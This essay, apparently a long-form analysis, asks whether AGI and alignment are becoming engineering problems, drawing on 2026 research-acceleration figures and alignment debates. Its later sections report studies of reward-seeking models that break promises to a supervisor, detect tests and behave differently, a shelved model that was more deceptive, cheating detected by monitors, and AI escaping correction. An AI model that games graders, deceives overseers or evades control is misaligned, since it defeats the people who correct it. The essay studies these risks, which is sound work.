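The models did worse on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of inferring what a picture or video implies but does not directly show. One question is whether more books would fit in a pictured bookcase. Jack Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 476* that people answered 93.1 per cent of the questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra 53.6 per cent. Missing a decisive detail accounted for 21 per cent of the failures, and misidentifying an object or person for another 20 per cent. If Astra's errors divide in the same way, eliminating both kinds would raise its score to about 73 per cent, still well below people's.

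This seems to support LeCun's view that language models lack a good model of the physical world. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, finds it more interesting that they do so well at something many people thought would require a different kind of system. Both readings are reasonable. Only a series of scores over time could begin to show whether further training on images and video will be enough.

### Which positions the results weaken

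LeCun had another argument that fares much worse. He has said since 2023 that systems which write one token at a time are doomed because their errors accumulate. If each token has an independent chance e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

(1 − e)^n.

Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's October results took 1 million to 20 million tokens. For a 9 per cent success rate over a million tokens, e would have to be about 1 in 420,000. Some of those tokens probably went into separate attempts, but it is still far more likely that the model notices and corrects its mistakes, which the formula doesn't allow for, than that its error rate is so low. LeCun's claim about the physical world doesn't depend on this argument.

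Khoja and Hiscott's position has gained the most support. They expected ordinary research to remove most of the visible shortcomings, and in mathematical reasoning it did so within a year. Long-term memory, which they named as an exception, is still a problem. Altman's statement needs more support, because OpenAI could not predict which of the 4,000 problems its model would solve, and it has not said publicly that it can predict when a model will learn on the job.

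Benson-Tilsen has to explain how a system without the important ideas could prove the Unique Games Conjecture. His partial answer is that when a language model does something impressive, people should conclude partly that the model is more intelligent than they thought, and partly that the task needed less general intelligence. This is sometimes right, as it was with chess. But if he applies it to every new success, no result can count against him until AGI has arrived. The 2026 results should at least reduce his confidence that several ideas are missing. Under the waiting-time model, even a small shift towards one missing idea or none greatly raises the chance of AGI soon.

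Byrnes's position is harder to test in this way. He expects language models to be very useful but to stop short of superintelligence, so a proof of a famous conjecture hardly conflicts with his view. If a language model entered an unfamiliar field, built its own understanding over months, and surpassed the experts, that would be strong evidence against him.

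## What changes when AI systems do the research

If AI systems could dependably find missing ideas, a company could get those ideas by paying for computation. The research and engineering stages would then overlap. AGI might still need an idea that nobody has, but developers could rely on a known method of finding it, which is to run automated researchers until one succeeds. On a smaller scale, a construction firm can already promise a bridge before designing every joint, because its designers have always worked out such joints in time.

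To make a promise like that about AGI, a company would need to know how often an attempt succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance p of finding the idea, the chance that at least one of n attempts finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of finding an idea, 3,000 attempts give about a 95 per cent chance of finding it, and a company can draw up a budget. But nobody knows the chance per attempt for an idea that AGI still needs. It could be zero, if every copy of a model has the same blind spot. If zero and one in a thousand are equally likely, 3,000 attempts give about a 48 per cent chance, and spending more on attempts cannot raise it above 50 per cent.

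OpenAI solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of 4,000 open mathematics problems. It could reasonably expect a similar rate on a few thousand more of the same kind, but it couldn't have promised a solution to any particular one. Somebody building AGI needs a solution to a particular problem, so that overall rate is less help to them, unless many different ideas would work.

### Less work between an idea and its test

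In his 2025 debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski argued that AI can speed up AI research even if people still have the ideas. He said that AI companies concentrate on programming and on agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, partly because their own researchers do that kind of work. If AI takes over the laborious parts, the researchers can spend more time thinking creatively and find out sooner whether an idea works. He therefore expected changes of method as important as the reasoning models to come faster and faster. Drawing on *AI 2027*, he added that language models only have to improve at the abilities that speed up AI research, because their other abilities can catch up later.

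Demski thought that AI might eventually reach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from what people already know. An idea may be missing only because half of it is in one paper, half is in another, and nobody has read both. An engineer can ask colleagues and search the literature, but can't read everything. A system that could read everything would supply some of these missing ideas without doing anything that Benson-Tilsen would call creative.

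Benson-Tilsen expected a much smaller effect. He wrote that people with "10x the spare time" don't have ten times as many ideas of the kind he means, because such ideas usually take deep familiarity with a problem and a long struggle.

He expected AI to be worse at long struggles than at short jobs because of how it is trained. Natural selection acted on how an animal's whole life turned out, so it could favour a genetic change that improved thinking over twenty years as easily as one that improved it over half a second. Developers, however, mostly train models on short tasks with clear instructions, many of them similar. If he is right, models should automate the clearly defined parts of research first and get stuck on the rest.

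Demski doubted that AGI depends on ideas this rare. Besides his example of faster programs, he cited rocket engines, which an engineer may improve several times in a career without being a genius. He conceded that progress in one field doesn't normally solve another's problems. For example, nobody expects advances in linguistics to settle questions in physics, though that would be more plausible if linguists grew excited about physics and tried hard. Analogies can't show which kind of idea AGI needs, but since the debate AI companies have published figures on which parts of research their systems can do.

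### What the agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts the work of the company's agents using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Building is mostly *implementation*, which means writing code and preparing data. Running and analysing make up the *experiment*. Deciding and designing include the *choice of problem* and of the idea to try.

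In January 2026, OpenAI's agents mostly wrote code. By August they were doing more of every kind of work, especially giving technical help and monitoring training runs. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. But high-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. This share probably understates the agents' role in planning somewhat, because a good decision takes fewer words than a program.

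OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had stepped in at least once to help the agents in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

On 18 November OpenAI published a follow-up report, with figures for tasks that agents finished without any help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated these success rates:

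| Task | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% in March | 46% in October |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% in March | 35% in October |
| Watching training runs for problems | – | 79%, August to October |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | – | 25%, August to October |

These are success rates on the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and OpenAI warned that the choice may have changed. If researchers learn what an agent is good at and give it more easy tasks, its success rate can rise without the agent improving. For example, an agent that completes 60 per cent of easy tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones would succeed 23 per cent of the time if 26 per cent of its tasks were easy, and 46 per cent of the time if 72 per cent were easy. The rates may also understate improvement, because OpenAI reported in September that researchers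 were delegating more ambitious work than before. The figures are good evidence that agents now save researchers a lot of work, but weaker evidence of how fast the agents are improving.

None of the four rates measures whether an agent can choose a good problem. The nearest evidence comes from interviews with OpenAI staff, summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The researchers criticised the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they were asked about, but that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped to generate key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, the agents had begun to contribute ideas within a few months, although "helped to generate" could mean anything from proposing a method to running the test that suggested it. One researcher had "no confidence"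 of keeping an edge in ideas for long.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means that 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate rests on opinions about a hypothetical trade, but it is much lower than one might guess from how long the agents run, which in October averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day.

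### Speeding up part of the work

A large gain in one part of a job can produce a small gain in the whole. If a share f of the time goes to work that AI makes s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Computer designers call this Amdahl's law. If half the work is unaffected, the job can never go more than twice as fast, even if AI does the other half instantly. Benson-Tilsen's doubt that AI would more than double the pace of research towards AGI therefore amounts to a guess that at least half of the time goes to something AI can't do.

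Suppose a field takes ten years on average to get one important idea into working form. Researchers spend two of those years on implementation, four on experiments, and four on working out what to try. The table shows what happens when AI makes different parts of this work ten times as fast. The last column uses the earlier waiting-time model to give the chance of finding two missing ideas within five years.

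| Work that AI makes ten times as fast | Years per idea | Overall speed-up | Chance of two ideas in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Implementation | 8.2 | 1.2 | 13% |
| Implementation and experiments | 4.6 | 2.2 | 30% |
| All three | 1 | 10 | 96% |

A tenfold gain in programming hardly affects the forecast, but a tenfold gain in everything makes success within five years very likely. The split of two, four and four years is invented, and nobody knows the true split. If most of the ten years is spent on tests that fail, Demski is right that faster testing is nearly as good as faster thinking.

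Experiments are also hard to speed up tenfold. An agent can write the code for a training run in minutes, but the run takes as long as before on the same computers. OpenAI expects computation to become a more important limit as other limits disappear, and its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

The table may be too optimistic about the third row, because it assumes that researchers who can spend most of their time thinking will have ideas correspondingly faster, which Benson-Tilsen denies. It may also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that people will keep doing the same research. When tests become cheap, researchers may try a thousand variations that would previously have been too expensive, and find by search what they would otherwise have had to think of.

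Drug companies have already been through a similar change. By one estimate, chemists in the 1980s and 1990s became able to make perhaps 800 times as many candidate molecules a year, and machines tested them far faster than people had. Yet Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. Stricter regulation and the good drugs already on the market explain some of the decline, but companies were also testing many more molecules against targets in the body that turned out to have little to do with the disease. AI researchers have an advantage because they can often find out in days whether a new training method works, whereas a drug trial takes years.

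### Whether AI progress as a whole has sped up

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed one model's above-trend score, that of Gemini 4 Argon, to more computation and organisational investment. A steady index is roughly what Amdahl's law predicts for a company where AI has mainly accelerated programming.

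Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, gave a different impression the next month. In an interview described in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. AI may be contributing a lot to progress that would otherwise have slowed, and a lab can release models more often without improving them any faster. The lab may also have sped up between the report and the interview. But his interview remark is weaker evidence than an index the company has tracked over time.

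The best evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, which let METR's staff examine its internal data for eleven weeks and interview about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capability index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies'.

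METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though probably less in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change. The main alternative is that people found better methods without much help from AI. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

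Even the acceleration is hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of Anthropic's released models could reflect either a lasting acceleration or a single jump, and that the unreleased models rule out the single jump. More people were surprised by the acceleration than he expected. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company's central estimate in the private version was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low.

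Anthropic has also published a figure that allows a rough check. It estimated that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, weighted by the time people would spend on it, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it did most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision. If AI had sped up only this 26 per cent, the whole would have become at most 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast, even if Claude's share took no time. METR's estimates imply that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. Either Claude also saved a lot of time on work that people led, which is quite plausible, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

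METR's estimate also applies to well-specified tasks, which are the easiest for developers to measure and train their models on. Anthropic could be improving its models twice as fast on these tasks without moving any faster towards an idea that AGI still needs.

### The forecasts for 2027

METR's assessment was the biggest reason the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts five days later. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a *Superhuman AI Researcher* will arrive. Roughly, this means AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. All six authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down considerably. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50 per cent chance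 of arriving before 2029. The six authors also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

As recently as August, the group's forecasts had hardly moved. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had preferred to forecast from how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtracted 1 from the speed-up and assumed that the remainder doubles at regular intervals, so that a factor of 1.5 would become 2, then 3, then 5. This measures implementation. In November they turned to research as a whole, and used several methods:

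| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
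| Run the group's earlier model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because several of the methods start from figures about the same company. The last method also gives a later date if the runs must match an estimate that AI was speeding up progress by only 1.2 times in May.

Even in the most aggressive version of the group's own model, a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November had less than a 4 per cent chance, so the apparent speed-up may mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in their model and reached no firm conclusion. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times, which is METR's figure when other companies' models are included, and AI caused 80 per cent of it, then AI has sped up progress by only about 1.3 times,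 and the case for 2027 is considerably weaker.

The least certain step is from doing research tasks to choosing them. In a typical run of the filtered model, AI already matched the median human researcher's research taste in September 2026. That seems generous, given what OpenAI's staff told interviewers about the agents' judgment and Epoch AI's finding that models settle for their first attempts. The forecast could still be right if taste improves as quickly as programming has, or if cheap experiments make up for poor taste.

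A Superhuman AI Researcher would not automatically turn AGI into an engineering problem either. By definition, a company would prefer it to the best human team, but even that team can't promise when it will find a missing idea. To make such a promise, the company would need to have seen its AI researchers find similarly hard ideas often enough to estimate how long the next one will take.

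## Whether making AGI safe is at the same stage

Building AGI and aligning it (making it do what its developers or users intend) are different goals, so one can be engineering while the other is still research. The Wrights flew in 1903, for example, but pilots had no reliable way to recover from a spin for about another ten years.

Alignment covers goals of very different difficulty. One is to make a chatbot refuse to help with crimes while still answering ordinary questions, and developers can at least measure their success at this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model, released by the company Reflection for anyone to download, that refuses or deflects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. A much harder goal is to ensure that a system more capable than its developers keeps working towards their aims, even when they can't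 check what it does.

### The rocket alignment problem

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue, "The Rocket Alignment Problem", to explain why he thought the harder goal needed new concepts. It is set in a world where people build powerful flying machines but have not worked out the mathematics of orbits. Beth, who works at a mathematics institute, tells a sceptic called Alfonso that nobody knows where to point a rocket to reach the Moon. Her colleagues are studying the simpler question of how fast a cannonball would have to go to circle a perfectly round, airless planet for ever. When Alfonso objects that this has little to do with real rockets, Beth replies that people who can't solve the simple case are too confused to solve the real one.

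With the right concepts, the answer takes one line. An object moving in a circle of radius R at speed v accelerates inwards at v²/R. Gravity has to supply this acceleration, g, so

v = √(gR).

For a planet like the Earth, with surface gravity of 9.8 metres per second squared and a radius of 6.37 million metres, the speed needed to orbit just above the surface is about 7.9 kilometres a second, ignoring air resistance. Without the concepts behind this calculation, people can build a stronger cannon but still can't aim it.

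Yudkowsky thought alignment researchers were in Beth's position because, even with unlimited computing power, they could not have said what program would reliably pursue a goal they chose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, worked on such idealised questions for years. In 2024 it announced that it would focus on policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

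The dialogue explains well what a missing concept is like, but it isn't evidence that alignment lacks one. Readers side with Beth partly because they know that physicists found the concepts she needs. Yudkowsky also doesn't explain why the dialogue's rocket builders couldn't learn from failed launches, as real ones do. When a SpaceX rocket blew up before reaching orbit in April 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2* (2023) that nobody seemed to have been hurt and that the company would try again once it had repaired the launch pad.

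Some researchers who experiment on language models also think the field lacks good concepts. Betley (2026) argues in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* that the language people use to describe these models is probably holding back alignment science. He suggests talking about "cognitive patterns", meaning computations inside an AI that influence its actions in particular contexts and that training strengthens or weakens. The term may turn out to be useful, but he presents it as a proposal, and a mature field would already have settled its basic vocabulary.

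### The alchemy argument

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a broader case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in a chapter called "An Alchemy, Not a Science". Ali Rahimi had compared machine learning as a whole to alchemy. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the comparison to alignment and draw a much stronger conclusion:

1. Engineering fields usually become reliable through trial and error.
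2. Alignment is still in its infancy, as chemistry was in the days of alchemy.
3. With a superintelligence, the first serious error would kill everyone.
4. So nobody should build one with anything like present methods.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the first step with submarines in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of their book's online supplement. Early submarines often crashed, flooded or exploded, and engineers learned from these failures until modern military submarines rarely imploded. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI researchers could also learn something from an early failure. But they think this would be only one step towards a field with safety manuals and a thorough account of how an artificial mind changes as it gets smarter, and they write that today's field "isn't close".

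The comparison with alchemy is fair in that alignment researchers have methods that work but can't say where those methods will stop working. Alchemists could similarly distil strong acids and purify metals, but without a theory they couldn't know that none of their recipes would turn lead into gold. The comparison is less useful for judging how long this early stage will last, since chemists inherited many of the alchemists' tools and procedures. In *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry*, Guzey (2023) used the same comparison to make an optimistic point, urging people to stop treating alignment as mathematics that only a genius could contribute to.

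### The case for learning from each model

OpenAI set out the opposing view in March 2025, in "How we think about safety and alignment". The company had once thought of AGI as a single moment when AI would become able to transform the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concluded that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, developers release a model, measure what goes wrong, correct it, and repeat with a slightly stronger model.

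This approach has produced models that mostly behave well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that most current language models were "pretty well aligned". He added that, if he had to choose, he would probably pick what Claude 3 Opus would want after careful reflection over what a typical human would.

Hubinger was still very worried about later models. He used his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from trivial through the steam engine, Apollo and P versus NP to impossible. He thinks that if developers only need to find visible misbehaviour and train it away, alignment is at most as hard as the steam engine, and he expects them to succeed. But he thinks it could easily be as hard as Apollo, because developers have barely encountered the worst problems yet. They will have to supervise systems whose work they can't evaluate,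 and find out whether a model behaves well for the right reasons.

Anthropic's researchers also admit that they don't have a full list of what needs doing. Their *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) calls it "a central challenge" to identify concrete work that people can do today to prevent catastrophes from future AI. NASA's engineers could break a Moon mission into orbiting, docking, landing and returning before they had done any of them. Nobody has broken down the harder alignment goal in a way that most researchers accept.

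### Prediction, detection and repair

If alignment were in its engineering stage, developers could predict before training how well a model would be aligned. Detecting and repairing flaws afterwards is also valuable, but it doesn't let anyone promise a result. Three news items from 2026 help show which of these things developers can do.

The first concerns *reward-seeking*. A model is reward-seeking if it works out what its *grader* (the process that scores its answers) will reward and acts on that. A reward-seeking model doesn't always cheat. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that sees a way to cheat on a programming test, decides that a grader would probably catch it, and solves the problem honestly. Its developers would see only good behaviour.

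Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to detect this. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy read that its grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other copy read the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, in a task that it could finish only by using the tool. They measured how often each copy broke its promise:

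| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

So the late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. The measurement also seems to capture what it is meant to. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports a test on a different model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to cheat. On a question of coding style, that model favored the grader by 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

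The growth of reward-seeking in o3 varied between tests and may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried and failed to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a course project, and Olmo 3 probably went through far less reinforcement learning than o3, but nobody could have predicted how much would produce the effect.

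Højmark and colleagues therefore detect reward-seeking but offer no way to fix it, and they explain why fixing it may be difficult. An aligned model and a reward-seeking one can behave identically while they are being graded, so punishing bad behaviour may teach a model only what is rewarded in that situation. They recommend that developers check for reward-seeking throughout training instead of waiting until a model is finished.

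The second item, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, is an attempt at prediction, published on 3 December 2026 by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They introduce a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common, and test it on several models and training methods. One prediction is that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as reward-seeking.

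A much simpler model shows why this could happen. Suppose an AI can earn reward through a habit that works on only one kind of task, or by thinking about the grader, which works on every kind. Each habit starts out 100 times as common as thinking about the grader. Each training step makes any strategy that works on that task 1 per cent more common relative to the others. After 1,000 steps on one kind of task, both strategies have grown equally, so the habit is still 100 times as common. If developers divide the 1,000 steps equally among ten kinds of task, each habit grows for only 100 steps, while thinking about the grader grows for all 1,000. Relative to each habit, thinking about the grader becomes 1.01⁹⁰⁰, or about 7,700, times as common as it was at the start, so it ends up about 77 times as common as each habit.

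*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with its own toy model, similarly concludes that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. This is worrying because developers have good reasons to vary their training, but it is also the kind of thing a mature field knows. It resembles the breeders' formula, which predicts the next few generations once somebody has measured the herd. For now, it is easier to use this knowledge to predict the direction of a change than its size in a particular product.

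Other attempts at prediction have had partial success. Reflection reports that measurements before reinforcement learning predicted whether a particular misbehaviour of its Beam model would grow or shrink. megasilverfist (2026), in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover*, describes a contest to predict how training a model to have more or less of one of 24 traits would change the others. On a scale where 0 means no information and about 0.85 was the best possible score, the leading entries scored between 0.30 and 0.36, depending on how the organisers counted blanks. By comparison, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pretraining loss very accurately from much smaller models.

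The third item also comes from OpenAI. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI detected these problems before release, so it lost a product launch but users weren't harmed. It had not predicted them, however, since it would presumably have trained the model differently if it had. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but outsiders can't tell how far it repaired the earlier model's faults or simply avoided them.

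Public evidence of repair is better for failures that people already know how to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents on repairing ten such failures, including deception and excessive agreement with users. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, and tried it for about half an hour on one processor. The best methods greatly reduced the failures, and also worked on new tests and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. So repair may be close to engineering for a flaw with a good public test, because developers can pay for more attempts and keep the best.

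Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because researchers can check a fix with a test instead of relying on a fallible person's judgment. They contrast these failures with problems for which nobody has such a test, like supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors. Reward-seeking makes the distinction more important, because a model that aims to please graders could pass the tests without being any more trustworthy.

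Some repairs also work better on some models than on others. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, aimed at traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, improved a model's behaviour on many other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced this on one small open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. OpenAI has not published its data, so outsiders can't yet repeat the training and expect the same result.

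### When a first failure can't be undone

Abram Demski argues that developers can retry failed attempts at capability. His argument does not carry over to alignment if a failure prevents any further attempts. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as a gap between before and after an AI becomes powerful enough to take control. Developers can correct the AI while it is too weak to do so, but once it could succeed if it tried, their method has to work the first time. They compare this with a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't recall for repairs. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars orbiter because one program gave figures in pounds of force and another read them as metric units.

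Testing alone is a poor defence against a single disastrous failure. If developers run n independent tests and see no serious failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Suppose people will use the system N times, and the developers want at most a 1 per cent chance that it ever fails seriously. The failure rate must then be below 0.01/N, so they need about 300N clean tests, or 300 for every real use. Developers of an ordinary product can avoid running so many tests by fixing faults as customers report them.

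The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not be true of a capable model. Højmark and colleagues found that when a grader and a user wanted different things, GPT-5.5 recognised the conflict as a test and then wrote the code that the user preferred. If a model can recognise tests, even a very large number of them without a failure may reveal little about how it will behave in use.

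People do sometimes succeed at the first attempt, though. In 2012 NASA lowered the Curiosity rover to the surface of Mars on cables from a hovering rocket stage. Engineers could not test the whole sequence on Earth, where gravity is stronger and the air is thicker, but it worked. The Manhattan Project's uranium bomb also worked without a full test beforehand. In both cases the engineers had tested the parts and had a theory they could trust beyond the range of their tests. People can therefore get a dangerous technology right the first time, but they need more understanding for this than for work they can repeat, and alignment researchers don't have it yet.

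One good reply from defenders of iteration is that weaker systems provide useful practice, because each new model may differ only a little from the last. People can control things without a theory if they move in small steps. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Qu, 2026) offers some support. Qu built a monitor from an early version of a coding model, without using any examples of that model cheating. After further training had made the model cheat more, the unchanged monitor could still detect the cheating and locate where it happened, and the same method helped to train it away. This is the right kind of test because it shows whether a safeguard still works after the system changes. But cheating on code is a familiar problem, and people could still check the later model.

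Developers learn the most from a weaker system's failure in testing when a stronger system would fail for the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares expect new problems to appear once an AI can escape correction, because only then would it gain anything by trying. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists a related worry, that a model may do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a different setting. Developers can look for early signs of this by giving weaker models a fake opportunity to escape, but a model may behave well because it recognises the trick.

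The other reply is that developers can keep failures small. They can limit what a model has access to, have other systems monitor it, and stop it if something looks wrong. OpenAI did much the same when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, having found the problems while it could still withhold the model. If such measures hold, people working on alignment can learn from mistakes for longer, perhaps long enough for AI systems to help with the harder problems. *Resources for Chapter 11*, another page of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists the hope of such help among the questions the chapter addresses. They reject it because they think an AI able to solve the problem would itself be too dangerous to trust.

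Their objection is weaker for an AI that only improves measurable behaviour, as Chen's agents did, than for one whose research people can't evaluate. They also assume that the first serious failure would be beyond repair, though an AI could do a lot of damage and still be stopped. But a developer who relies on being able to stop it needs evidence that the limits will hold against a system more capable than any it has tested. Tests on weaker models can provide that evidence only if the developer also knows how the next model will differ.
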